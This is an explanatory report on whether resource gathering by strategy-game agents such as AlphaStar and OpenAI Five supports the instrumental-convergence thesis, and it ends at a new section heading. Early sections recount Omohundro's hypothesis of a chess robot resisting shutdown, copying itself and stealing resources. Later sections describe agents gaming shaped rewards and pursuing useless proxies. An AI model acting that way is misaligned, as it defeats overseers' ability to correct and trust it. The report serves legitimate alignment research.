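# Resource and territory control by strategy-game AI agents, and whether it is evidence of instrumental convergence

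## What is claimed when a game-playing agent gathers resources?

Between 2017 and 2022, AI agents reached expert or superhuman play in chess, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy, and most of them gathered resources and took territory on the way to winning. In StarCraft II, a real-time war game, each player starts with one base and a few workers, who mine minerals and gas. Every building and soldier requires minerals, gas or both, and a player wins by destroying the opponent's buildings. Suppose that developers train an agent on this game and reward it only for winning, not for collecting minerals or building bases. Once it plays well, it will still start a match by building more workers and sending them to mine, and after a few minutes it will usually build a second base beside a fresh mineral field.

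An agent may gather resources because it learned that they are useful. In that case, larger incomes coincided with more wins over many matches, and training strengthened the habits that produced those incomes. Alternatively, people may have built the behavior into the game or the training. The designers of StarCraft II made armies require minerals, so nobody wins without mining. An agent's developers may also reward it directly for collecting resources, or start its training from recorded matches between humans, who all mine.

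Both readings can be true of the same agent, and the real cases are less clear-cut than the imagined one. The AI company DeepMind rewarded its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, for winning, but it first trained the agent on human matches and later penalized it for drifting from what it had learned there (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

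### The claim of instrumental convergence

The choice between these readings matters outside games because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. This claim depends on the distinction between final and instrumental value. Something has final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent wants it only because it leads to something else. Money has instrumental value for a person saving for a house and final value for a miser, but the two may behave identically for a while.

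In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". Acquiring resources is one of them. His favorite example was a chess robot. In a 2008 talk, published as a transcript under the title *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that a powerful chess robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. He reasoned that space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, including chess.

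Omohundro's robot seeks resources outside the game, computers and energy, in order to play better chess. The agents in this report can act only within a game, so everything they acquire is part of it. Their behavior can therefore be relevant to the reasoning behind Omohundro's prediction, that more resources lead to better results, but it is not an instance of what he predicted.

Some hold that drives for power and resources come from evolution, an objection that Omohundro (2016) reports and rejects in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. People still cite the game-playing agents because they gather resources without having evolved biologically, and so seem to be a counterexample.

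Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual form. The thesis is that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug of the kind that people feel. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, for example, without having a drive to file taxes.

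Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the definition more exact. Let U_k stand for one possible goal out of a large set, and let π_k be the course of action that best serves it:

π_k = argmax_π E[U_k | π]

π_k is the course of action π that gives the highest expected value of U_k. Suppose X is a broad class of courses of action, such as all those that involve gathering resources. X is instrumentally convergent if π_k falls inside X for the great majority of the goals in the set; the entry suggests 90 percent as an arbitrary threshold. No goal has to refer to X, and the agent doesn't need a separate part devoted to X. An agent can therefore gather resources without valuing them for their own sake, just as airplane passengers buy tickets in order to travel.

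The definition covers many goals, but an agent that plays to win StarCraft II has only one. Its mining shows at most that gathering resources serves that goal, and convergence would need the same result for other goals. X must also do better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. The more broadly X is defined, the less likely it is that a better alternative exists. Every plan in StarCraft II involves some mining, so there is no serious alternative to "gather resources". An alternative to "expand across the map" is to skip the second base and attack early with a small army.

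*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, which adds up the scores of the separate regions. Resources enlarge the set of actions open to the agent. If nothing that happens in a region changes the score, the agent is indifferent to that region, and anything it does there is purely instrumental. The paper shows that an agent loses nothing by gathering resources in such a region, provided that the gathering yields at least as many resources as it uses and draws only on resources the agent was not using elsewhere. More resources never reduce the agent's options, so it has a reason to gather them whenever they would make a better plan possible.

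A mineral field is such a region if the reward depends only on the result of the match. The proviso is harder to meet, because minerals spent on a worker in the third minute can't be spent on a soldier, and the opponent may attack in the fourth. Bostrom made the related reservation that agents competing with others of similar power may often find that investing in more resources is not worthwhile. Well-matched players in a strategy game are in this position, so even someone who believes in instrumental convergence should expect the agents to stop gathering at some point and fight.

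The philosopher Gallow disputes the general thesis in a draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?* Using decision theory, he concludes that an agent with randomly selected desires has no better than even odds of choosing to acquire resources. One reply is that his models leave out the relevant actions, those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. Strategy games are full of such actions, which is part of their appeal as a test.

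An agent could come to gather resources in at least two ways. It might represent itself as able to achieve more when it has more, and plan accordingly. Arbital judged that machine learning systems as of 2016 fell well short of such planning, but described another route, in which a system happens to gain resources, its results improve, and training reinforces whatever led to the gain. The agents discussed here learned largely by this kind of reinforcement, so "it learned that resources are useful" may describe a well-trained habit rather than an explicit belief.

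### How the agents learn to play

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions, so π(a | o_1, …, o_t) is the probability that the agent takes action a after observing o_1 through o_t. In OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, a neural network computes these probabilities using about 159 million parameters, which training adjusts. At an average step, the network chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions.

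Training adjusts a game-playing agent to maximize a numerical training reward. This reward may differ from the win condition, the state of the game that the rules define as victory. In Dota 2, where two teams of five heroes fight over a map, a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy's base. A sparse reward depends only on the result of the game, while a shaped reward also depends on intermediate events, such as gaining gold.

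Suppose an agent wins two matches, collecting 10,000 gold in the first and 20,000 in the second. With a sparse reward of 1 for a win, it receives 1 both times, so the extra gold is worth collecting only if it makes winning more likely. With a shaped reward that also adds 0.0001 for each piece of gold, the agent receives 2 for the first win and 3 for the second. The extra gold now increases its reward even if it does not improve its chances of winning, so an observer who sees the agent collecting gold cannot tell whether it is responding to the reward for gold or the reward for winning.

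Developers shape rewards because sparse ones are hard to learn from. In StarCraft II, an agent has up to 10^26 possible actions at each step and, as DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains, must take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. If it loses, the result doesn't show which action was the mistake. OpenAI Five's shaped reward also rewarded collecting resources, among other things, and Berner and colleagues describe these additional rewards as important for successful training.

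In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones. According to OpenAI, an early version played 180 years' worth of games a day this way and used no human data. A known weakness of self-play is that an agent can cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous self each time. DeepMind trained AlphaStar against a league of current and past agents to avoid such cycles.

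Imitation learning trains a model to predict and reproduce the recorded actions of human players. AlphaStar ranked above 84 percent of human players after imitation learning alone, before it was trained with any reward for winning. An agent trained this way will mine because the players in its data mined, whether or not it has learned anything about what mining is good for.

Researchers separate such influences by ablation, which means removing one part of a system to measure what it contributes. AlphaStar's training used an estimate of its prospects, which Vinyals and colleagues based on the opponent's side of the game as well as its own. When they removed the information about the opponent, the average win rate in their test fell from 82 to 22 percent. An ablation to study resource gathering would remove the reward for gold, or the human data, and check whether the agent still gathers.

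All four games are also zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, its opponents lose. Since only relative position counts, an agent has a reason to deny resources to its opponents as well as to collect them. Diplomacy has seven players, so two can profit together at the expense of a third, and cooperation is part of playing it well.

### The four agents and the level they reached

The agents differ in what there was for them to acquire and in how well they played.

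| Agent | Game | Year | What counts as a resource | What counts as territory | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (DeepMind) | Chess, also Go and shogi | 2017; journal paper 2018 | Material, the pieces a player has on the board | Squares that a player's pieces control | Superhuman |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | Dota 2 | 2019 | Gold and experience points | Parts of the map that a team's heroes and towers control | Beat the world champions under restricted rules |
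| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | StarCraft II | 2019 | Minerals and gas | Bases beside mineral fields | Above 99.8% of ranked players, not above the best humans |
| CICERO (Meta) | Diplomacy | 2022 | Supply centers, each of which supports one unit | Provinces, 34 of which are supply centers | Top 10% of league participants who played more than one game |

An agent's skill level matters to the argument because a superhuman player's habits are better evidence of what winning requires than those of a player people can still beat. A beatable agent may gather too much or too little, or may just be copying how the humans it learned from gathered. Of the four agents, only AlphaZero is superhuman without qualification.

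OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on April 13, 2019. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI then opened the agent to the public for four days, and it lost 42 of 7,257 games, a win rate of 99.4 percent. But the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, some before play had properly begun.

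AlphaStar played without such restrictions on the game, under an anonymous account on the official StarCraft II server. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each of the game's three playable races. This placed it above 99.8 percent of ranked players, but not necessarily above the top professionals. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said in DeepMind's announcement that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Anonymity also made it harder for opponents to target the agent. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches did not directly test how well it would hold up against people who played it repeatedly and looked for ways to exploit it.

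CICERO had to negotiate in writing with human players as well as move its units. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that, over 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO averaged more than double the score of the human players. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game in that league. The paper describes this result as "human-level".

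## How can we tell whether an agent values resources as a means or as an end?

Acquisition can enter an agent's play in four ways. It may be the win condition, as in Diplomacy, where a player wins by holding 18 supply centers. The training reward may include it, as OpenAI Five's did by rewarding gold. The agent may have learned it from human examples, as AlphaStar did from StarCraft II matches. Or the agent may have learned through its own play that resources are a means to winning, which the other three cases don't involve.

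Several of these explanations can hold at once. For example, OpenAI Five received a reward for gold, and gold also buys items that help a team win. Evidence for one explanation is therefore not evidence against the others.

### A ten-minute game

The explanations predict different behavior in a small invented game that lasts ten minutes. A worker costs 50 coins and earns 50 coins a minute until the end. Players can also buy soldiers at any time, but nobody can attack before the game ends, and the player with the larger army at that point wins.

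Developers train two agents on this game. The win agent is rewarded only for winning. The coin agent is rewarded for every coin it gathers, with no deduction for the coins it spends. OpenAI Five's training included a reward of this kind. According to Berner and colleagues, the agent kept its reward for gold even after it spent or lost the gold.

A worker that an agent buys at minute t earns 50 × (10 − t) coins by the end. After subtracting its price, the purchase changes the number of coins available for soldiers by

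50 × (10 − t) − 50 = 50 × (9 − t)

| Time of purchase | Coins the worker earns by the end | Change in coins available for soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | 300 | +250 |
| 8:30 | 75 | +25 |
| 9:00 | 50 | 0 |
| 9:30 | 25 | −25 |

The win agent therefore buys workers until minute 9 and then saves for soldiers. Reinvesting the earnings in more workers makes early purchases better, but it doesn't change the deadline. The coin agent's reward depends only on what a worker earns, which is positive until the last second, so it buys workers to the end and finishes without an army.

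For the first nine minutes, the two agents make identical purchases. An observer who saw only those minutes couldn't tell which agent was playing to win, even from a thousand matches.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward from its behavior. When the behavior is optimal under two or more different rewards, the experiment can't tell them apart. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this problem experimental unidentifiability and proves that an experimenter who is free to choose the environments can remove it with a small number of them. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about units, such as whether the reward is in dollars or cents. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments typically suffice if they differ enough.

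A common method of learning rewards from people's choices tends to treat means as ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The method assumes that people choose whatever is rewarding now, so it assigns reward to things that people choose for their later benefits. Applied to StarCraft II players, it would probably assign reward to minerals themselves, even though players collect them to spend on units and buildings.

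### Where a means and an end come apart

The win agent stops buying workers once more of them would no longer help it win, but the coin agent keeps buying them. Researchers have looked for the same difference in simpler games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one called Monster Gridworld, in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when it collides with a monster. Shields protect the agent, but picking one up earns no reward. Agents trained on games of 100 or 200 steps collected shields while there were monsters. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples.

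None of these agents received a reward for shields, so an agent's failure to stop acquiring something doesn't prove that it was rewarded for acquiring it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found the same with keys and chests in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent received a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game and classes most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as approximately "non-distinguishing", because an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that doesn't. The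 first nine minutes of the worker game are also non-distinguishing.

Stopping is not conclusive evidence either. The agent may have copied the habit from human players. An agent rewarded for the number of coins it held at the end would also stop buying workers at minute 9, since workers bought after that cost more than they bring in.

Such a hoarder would differ from the win agent only in keeping its savings, which the win agent spends entirely on soldiers. Giving up resources for the goal is thus a further sign that they are a means. Buying a worker in the third minute doesn't count, because the agent expects to get more coins back. AlphaZero's piece sacrifices in chess, discussed below, are the obvious case to examine.

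Rewarding an agent for a means can keep it from ever using that means to reach its goal. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state model, given here with illustrative numbers. The agent gets a reward of 100 at the goal and −1 in the state just before it, and after each success it waits about 100 steps before it can try again. Repeating this cycle yields an average of just under 1 per step. If the developers change the −1 to 5 to encourage progress toward the goal, the agent can get 5 per step by staying just short of the goal, but only about 1 per step by continuing the cycle. It therefore stays, which yields −1 per step under the original reward, the worst result possible. Marklund and colleagues also cite an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* that climbed a ladder on the way to a key and remained on the top rung because its learned reward was high there.

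An agent that wins at expert level can't have gone this wrong. But a reward term can teach an agent to sacrifice resources. If developers also rewarded the coin agent heavily for each soldier, it would buy soldiers whether or not they helped it win. OpenAI Five received a small reward for some of the gold it spent, and a script chose most of its purchases, so its spending is poor evidence of what it valued. An apparent sacrifice may also be a blunder, unless such sacrifices tend to lead to wins.

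Changing the goal can make the two agents behave differently from the first purchase onward. Suppose a soldier costs 50 coins and the first player to field one now wins. A win agent trained under the new rule spends its first 50 coins on a soldier and never buys a worker, while the coin agent buys workers as before. Experiments that change the goal but keep the game the same, also discussed below, rely on this contrast.

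A network that learned to win under one rule usually cannot detect that the goal has changed, so developers have to train a new agent to test a different goal. Comparing the two agents shows which behavior each goal favors in that game, but it gives only indirect evidence of what the original network was pursuing.

To test a finished agent, an experimenter can change its situation instead. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently once that outcome was guaranteed. For example, a coffee-fetching robot intends to get beans because it would skip that step if the beans were guaranteed. This definition counts both means and ends as intended, so guaranteeing the coins wouldn't distinguish the win agent from the coin agent. Guaranteeing the win would distinguish them, because only the win agent would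 then have no further reason to buy workers.

The test is fully reliable only for agents that would find the best course of action after any such change. Ward and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the test matches an agent's subjective intention, provided the agent changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. AlphaStar trained on matches it could lose, so it might keep mining out of habit in a match where losing was impossible.

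Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model that had to reach a goal square in a maze. The model fetched a key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, but in 17 percent of runs when they removed the door. It therefore treated the key mostly as a means, but not entirely, because 75 percent of its wrong moves without the door still led towards the key. In another maze, two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67 percent of runs.

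The last sign comes from ablation, in which developers train a new agent without the reward for acquiring resources and without human examples. If the new agent still acquires resources, only the win condition and its own learning can explain why, and the rules of the game show whether the win condition consists in acquisition. This result shows that an agent would gather resources without a reward for doing so, but the original agent may still have gathered them for the reward. If the new agent doesn't gather resources, it may simply have learned too little from a sparse reward.

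All of these signs are harder to interpret if the agent may be unskilled. A player who buys workers in the last minute may be pursuing coins with perfect skill, or may be trying to win and playing badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't show which is true. Many combinations of a goal and a way of planning produce the same behavior, and neither observing the agent in more environments nor preferring the simplest explanation singles out the right one. Amin and Singh avoid the problem by assuming that the agent acts optimally.

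An observer therefore needs independent evidence of skill. For game-playing agents, results against strong opponents provide it, because an agent that beats world champions has probably learned how long a purchase takes to pay for itself. Shah and colleagues offer another check, which they call provisional. They count a model as capable of a task if it can learn to do it well with a little extra training. If an agent needs only a few practice matches to learn to stop buying at minute 9, it probably didn't overbuy for lack of ability.

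### A learned means and a learned desire

Even an agent that shows all of these signs may have nothing in its network that represents resources as a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes goals, which combine with knowledge of the world to guide behavior flexibly, from habits, which may not be rational. A network could play the ten-minute game perfectly with just the habit of buying a worker whenever it has 50 coins and more than a minute left. If workers then cost 100 coins, buying them would stop being worthwhile at minute 8. An agent that understood why it was buying workers would stop then, but one with only the habit would continue until minute 9.

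Shah and colleagues call anything that an agent's behavior is consistent with pursuing a goal, even if the agent has no internal representation of it or "desire" for it. Different parts of one agent can fit different goals, which makes it hard to name a single goal for the whole agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of a level. One part of the agent, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come, and another, the actor, chose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times that it got there.

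Some researchers therefore look inside the network. Arghal and colleagues used probes, small models that read information out of a network's internal activity, to recover a rough map of the maze, including the goal's location, and some of the model's next moves. The model's actions broadly agreed with what they recovered. Berner and colleagues, who write that "it is often difficult to infer the intentions" of such agents, had used a similar method on OpenAI Five. From its internal state, they predicted which enemy buildings a hero would soon help destroy, and how the hero would rank within its team in resources collected by the end of the game. So the network contained information about future wealth, but that doesn't mean it was aiming at wealth. Stronger evidence would come from altering that information and seeing whether the agent played differently.

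*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes both the behavioral and the internal approach, partly because they assume that an observer can list the possible goals. This objection is weaker in a strategy game, where the rules, the reward and the human data suggest a short list. But the list could still miss a goal, since few people would have included "keep going right" for the agent trained to reach a coin.

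Resource gathering that an agent has learned as a means is enough for instrumental convergence as Arbital defines it. Whether the agent values resources as a means or as an end matters more for predicting what it will do in a new situation. An agent that gathers resources only because they help will stop when they no longer help. One that has learned to want them, or has a rigid enough habit of gathering them, will keep gathering them, like the agent that collected keys it couldn't use.

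## How did AlphaStar build its economy and spread across the map?

A player wins StarCraft II only by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, so saved minerals and extra bases don't count toward the result. Workers and bases matter because they pay for an army, and a player with four bases can lose to one with a single base and a better army. Extra bases can postpone defeat because the opponent must destroy them too, but any cheap building hidden in a corner of the map does that just as well.

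### What workers and bases are worth

Workers carry minerals to the base in loads of five from a field that normally has eight patches. Only one worker can mine a patch at a time, but two share it easily because one mines while the other carries its load home. A third often has to wait or look for another patch, and a fourth adds nothing. In the *Game Guide* published by Blizzard, the game's maker, Nebu recommends two or three workers per patch, or 16 to 24 for the field, plus three for each of the base's two gas geysers.

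In *Scientifically measuring mining speed*, the player PiousFlea (2010) found that a field yields about 672 minerals a minute with 16 workers and 816 with 24. These are minutes on the game's internal clock, which runs 1.4 times as fast as real time in competitive matches (Liquipedia, *Game Speed*), so the yields per real minute are about 940 and 1,140. The measurements come from the first version of the game, but later versions changed only how much the patches hold and left mining speed the same.

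Each of the first 16 workers therefore earns about 59 minerals per real minute, while the next eight average 25 each. A Protoss worker, called a probe, costs 50 minerals, according to the fan guide *The Probe*. One of the first 16 earns back its price in about 51 seconds, and one of the next eight takes about two minutes. Income per added worker falls gradually, and the seventeenth and eighteenth still mine at nearly the full rate.

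A second base doesn't increase mineral income until the player has enough workers to use it. The table extends PiousFlea's measurements to two equal fields, with the workers divided evenly between them.

| Workers mining minerals | Minerals per real minute, one base | Minerals per real minute, two bases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 470 | 470 |
| 16 | 940 | 940 |
| 24 | 1,140 | 1,410 |
| 32 | 1,140 | 1,880 |

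Nebu therefore advises players to expand when their mineral field starts to fill with workers. A new base also gives access to two more geysers and can produce its own workers. Players eventually need one because mineral fields run out. In the current version of the game, half the patches hold 1,800 minerals and half hold 900, according to StarCraft Wiki. Two workers empty a 900-mineral patch in less than eight minutes, and an average match lasts about ten.

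Expanding early leaves a player more exposed to attack, because they have spent minerals on a base instead of soldiers and now have two places to defend. Some fields contain rich minerals, which workers collect in loads of seven, but Nebu warns that these fields tend to be in places that are hard to defend.

Players therefore value map control, which means having an army that can move around the map more freely than the opponent's. It lets a player build new bases in relative safety and attack the opponent's before they have produced more resources than they took to build. It also lets a player see more of the map, because players see only what is near their own units and buildings. Territory in StarCraft II is mostly ground that an army can protect, so a player can hold a large part of the map without building anything on it.

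### What AlphaStar was rewarded for

At the end of each training match, AlphaStar received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues also penalized it for drifting from human play and, in some matches, rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human match. They did not reward minerals, workers or bases as such. But a human strategy can include an early second base, so rewarding AlphaStar for following that strategy may have indirectly encouraged it to expand.

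The reward for the result was undiscounted, meaning that a win counted the same however long it took. Many learning agents value later rewards less. If an agent's reward shrank by 0.01 percent with each step of the game, a win after 5,000 steps would earn 0.61 of the full reward and one after 20,000 steps only 0.14. The agent would then have a reason to attack early even if a longer match gave it a somewhat better chance of winning. AlphaStar had no such reason, so it could build workers whose benefit came late, provided that it survived until then.

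This describes the version that reached Grandmaster in 2019. An earlier version, which played professionals in December 2018, consisted of many agents with different objectives. In its announcement, DeepMind explained that one agent might have to beat a particular competitor, while another might have to beat many competitors and build more of a certain unit. The announcement doesn't list each agent's objectives, so an outsider can't rule out that an agent with unusually many workers built them because of an objective other than winning.

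### The matches against TLO and MaNa

The December 2018 version played two professionals from Team Liquid in private, beating Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0 on December 12 and Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0 a week later. Both sides played Protoss in every match, always on the map Catalyst. This suited MaNa, a Protoss specialist, better than TLO, who normally plays Zerg. DeepMind announced the results on January 24, 2019, and the same day showed a live match in which MaNa beat a new agent.

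AlphaStar had two advantages over its opponents in the private matches. It received information about everything within sight of its units at once, whereas a human has to move a camera around the map. It could also act extremely fast in battle. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) measured the players' speed over five-second periods. In every match it won against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 actions a minute or more in combat. Korzekwa found no clear case of a human fighting at that speed in 15 recordings of professional matches, and one human winner peaked at 215. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he thought the question was harder to settle than many critics did.

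An agent that controls its soldiers better than its opponents do can win with an economy that a slower player would lose with, so the ten wins are weak evidence that AlphaStar built its economy well.

The same advantages affected how AlphaStar held the map. Irpan, a machine learning specialist who used to follow professional StarCraft, describes it controlling three groups of Stalkers, a mobile ranged unit, at once as they attacked MaNa's army and withdrew. Korzekwa thought that seeing the whole map made this easier. The agent that lost the live match had to use a camera, and he found that it split its forces less readily and was less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map. That agent had also trained for only seven days, so the camera may not have been the cause.

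If one viewer read the recording correctly, AlphaStar lost the live match to an opponent with a smaller economy. The viewer wrote, in the replies to the match report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), that the agent had far better income than MaNa after the early raids. MaNa then kept threatening the agent's base with soldiers carried in a flying transport, and the agent failed to deal with them.

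### Why build more workers than professionals do?

The most unusual feature of AlphaStar's economy was its large number of workers. DeepMind reported that the agents favored risky early attacks at the start of training and later discarded them for other strategies. One was "gaining economic strength by over-extending a base with more workers", which players call oversaturation.

Professionals commonly aim for about 16 workers on a mineral field and send any extra to a new base. Irpan noted that players had massed workers before, but often stopped short of a field's maximum income because each additional worker earned less. In his summary, AlphaStar never stopped building workers, even when this delayed its first expansion. The match report listed oversaturating mineral fields among the decisions professionals would consider questionable.

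These descriptions come from observers, and no systematic count of workers in the matches against TLO and MaNa appears to exist. It is therefore unclear how many extra workers AlphaStar built, whether all its agents built extra workers, and how many TLO and MaNa had at the same moments. DeepMind released recordings of all 11 matches, so anyone with the game could count the workers.

Irpan suggested that the extra workers served as insurance against raids. Raiding an opponent's workers is a standard tactic, and Nebu recommends attacking those on minerals because they are numerous and exposed. Suppose a raid kills eight workers at a player's only base. If the player had 16, income falls by half, from 940 to 470 minerals a minute. If the player had 24, it falls by only 18 percent, from 1,140 to 940. The eight extra workers cost 400 minerals and earn about 200 a minute before the raid.

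AlphaStar encountered raids on workers during training. DeepMind mentions agents that sacrificed two Oracles, which are flying units, to disrupt an opponent's workers. If AlphaStar built extra workers as insurance against raids, an agent trained against opponents that never raided should build fewer, but DeepMind did not report testing this.

AlphaStar may instead have built the extra workers for its next base. Nebu advises players to transfer some workers to a new base, and a player who already has 24 gains 270 minerals a minute by dividing them between two fields, so building the workers first can be reasonable. A Nexus, the Protoss base, costs 400 minerals, the same as eight workers. A player with 16 workers who buys both, in either order, ends up with an income of 1,410 minerals a minute. Buying the workers first raises income to 1,140 while the player saves for the Nexus. If the player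 buys the Nexus first, income stays at 940 for longer, but the second field becomes available earlier and the player can soon build workers in two places.

Oversaturation is therefore not obviously wasteful if a second base follows soon. Otherwise the player gives up income, because 32 workers on one field gather no more than 24 would. An agent that valued minerals for their own sake would then have a strong reason to expand. If AlphaStar stayed on one full field for a long time, safety, habit or a planned attack would explain it better than a desire for minerals.

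The extra workers may also have paid off only because of how AlphaStar fought and whom it trained against. A forum user made this argument in *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24*. If the agent controls its Stalkers so well that it wins almost every battle, opponents can beat it only by killing its workers, so it gains more from protecting its income than from a larger army or a faster expansion. A player with ordinary control would lose battles because it had spent minerals on extra workers instead of soldiers. The user added that if agents with different speed limits all built extra workers, this would suggest the strategy was good in general.

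Vinyals and colleagues later trained agents under a range of speed limits and reported how well the agents played, but not how many workers they built. Agents with lower limits played worse. Agents with higher limits also played worse, which surprised the researchers, possibly because these agents spent more of their training on refining how they fought than on learning varied strategies. This supports the premise that speed affects which strategy an agent learns, but doesn't show that speed affects how many workers it builds.

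Vinyals and Silver, who led the project, said AlphaStar's most experienced agents trained on about 10 million matches, in which their opponents were other agents from the same league. If those opponents raided more often than people do, or fought in ways that people can't, building extra workers could be the right choice in training but a mistake against humans. The human matches used for imitation could also have contributed, since weaker players may build too many workers. But DeepMind reported that the strategy spread as league training progressed, which suggests that imitation was not the whole explanation.

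AlphaStar may have built the extra workers as insurance or to prepare for a second base. Both would be means to winning, and the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. The extra workers could also be an adaptation to the league, which would make them a means to winning mainly in AlphaStar's own training. None of these explanations requires the agent to value workers or minerals for themselves.

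If extra workers were a good strategy for people too, professionals should have copied it. Viewers disagreed about the strategy from the start. One hoped it would challenge what players thought they knew about the game. Another, in the replies to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, suggested that players consider two workers per patch enough only because Blizzard displays a target of 16 above each base. Someone replied that this gave AlphaStar too much credit. PiousFlea's measurements support the target, since workers beyond it earn less than half as much on average.

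Later forum claims about whether professionals adopted the strategy also conflict, and they rest on people's memories of matches. Nobody appears to have compared worker numbers in tournaments before and after January 2019. Even a reliable comparison would be hard to interpret, because professionals build extra workers for other reasons, for example when an opponent's army has trapped them on one base or they are about to move to another. If professionals did not adopt the strategy, the forum user's argument that they lack AlphaStar's control of its soldiers would explain why.

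### When did AlphaStar expand?

Knowing when AlphaStar founded its second base would help to choose between these explanations. If it did so soon after the first mineral field filled up with workers, the extra workers were probably meant for the new base. A long delay would suggest that they were insurance, or that AlphaStar planned to attack from one base. Irpan's remark that AlphaStar delayed its first expansion is the most direct description available, but he gives no times and doesn't say how much later than a professional it expanded.

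Nobody appears to have systematically compared AlphaStar's expansions with those of professional players either. Korzekwa analyzed recordings of both, but he measured the speed of their actions, not their economies. A fair comparison would need matches between Protoss players on similar maps, because the safety of a second base depends on the terrain and on the units the opponent can build. It would also have to treat AlphaStar's agents separately, because those in the ten private matches had different preferences and an average might not describe any of them.

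Vinyals and colleagues published a figure showing how many of each unit the Protoss agents built as training progressed. They left out workers to make it easier to read, so it gives no information about oversaturation.

The agents in that figure belong to the 2019 version, which played under stricter conditions than the December 2018 version that faced TLO and MaNa. DeepMind's (2019) announcement of the results emphasized the camera and the stronger limits on actions. Irpan reports that the 2018 version could take up to 50 actions in five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute. The 2019 version could take at most 22 in that time, not counting duplicates. The two limits aren't strictly comparable because the game counts actions in its own way, but the difference was visible in play. In matches where players believed they had met the new version, Korzekwa found that it peaked at about 380 actions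 a minute, outside combat.

The new version also played all three races, on four maps instead of one, so observations of the earlier agents' economies may not apply to it. Some viewers reported that it also built extra workers, which would weaken the idea that the habit depended on extreme speed. But they gave no counts, and the new version had again trained against other agents.

AlphaStar's network received the number of workers at each of its bases and the minerals left in each patch. If it built too many workers, a lack of this information was not the reason.

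Korzekwa also describes mistakes in the matches attributed to the new version. The agent sometimes trapped itself inside its own base with its buildings, or crowded its army into a narrow passage. In one match that it had clearly lost, the suspected AlphaStar used the Terran race's ability to lift buildings into the air, where some enemy units couldn't reach them. This delayed its defeat under the game's rules but gained it no resources or territory. An agent rewarded only for the result has no reason to concede, but Korzekwa's description doesn't show whether that was why it lifted the buildings.

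Vinyals and colleagues released recordings of all the matches AlphaStar played online in 2019. The recordings cover the agent at three stages: after only imitating human players, after 27 days of league training, and after 44 days. Counting workers and expansions at each stage would show whether training to win made AlphaStar build a larger economy than it had learned from people, or only made it better at using an economy of the same size.

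## How much of OpenAI Five's farming was paid for by its reward?

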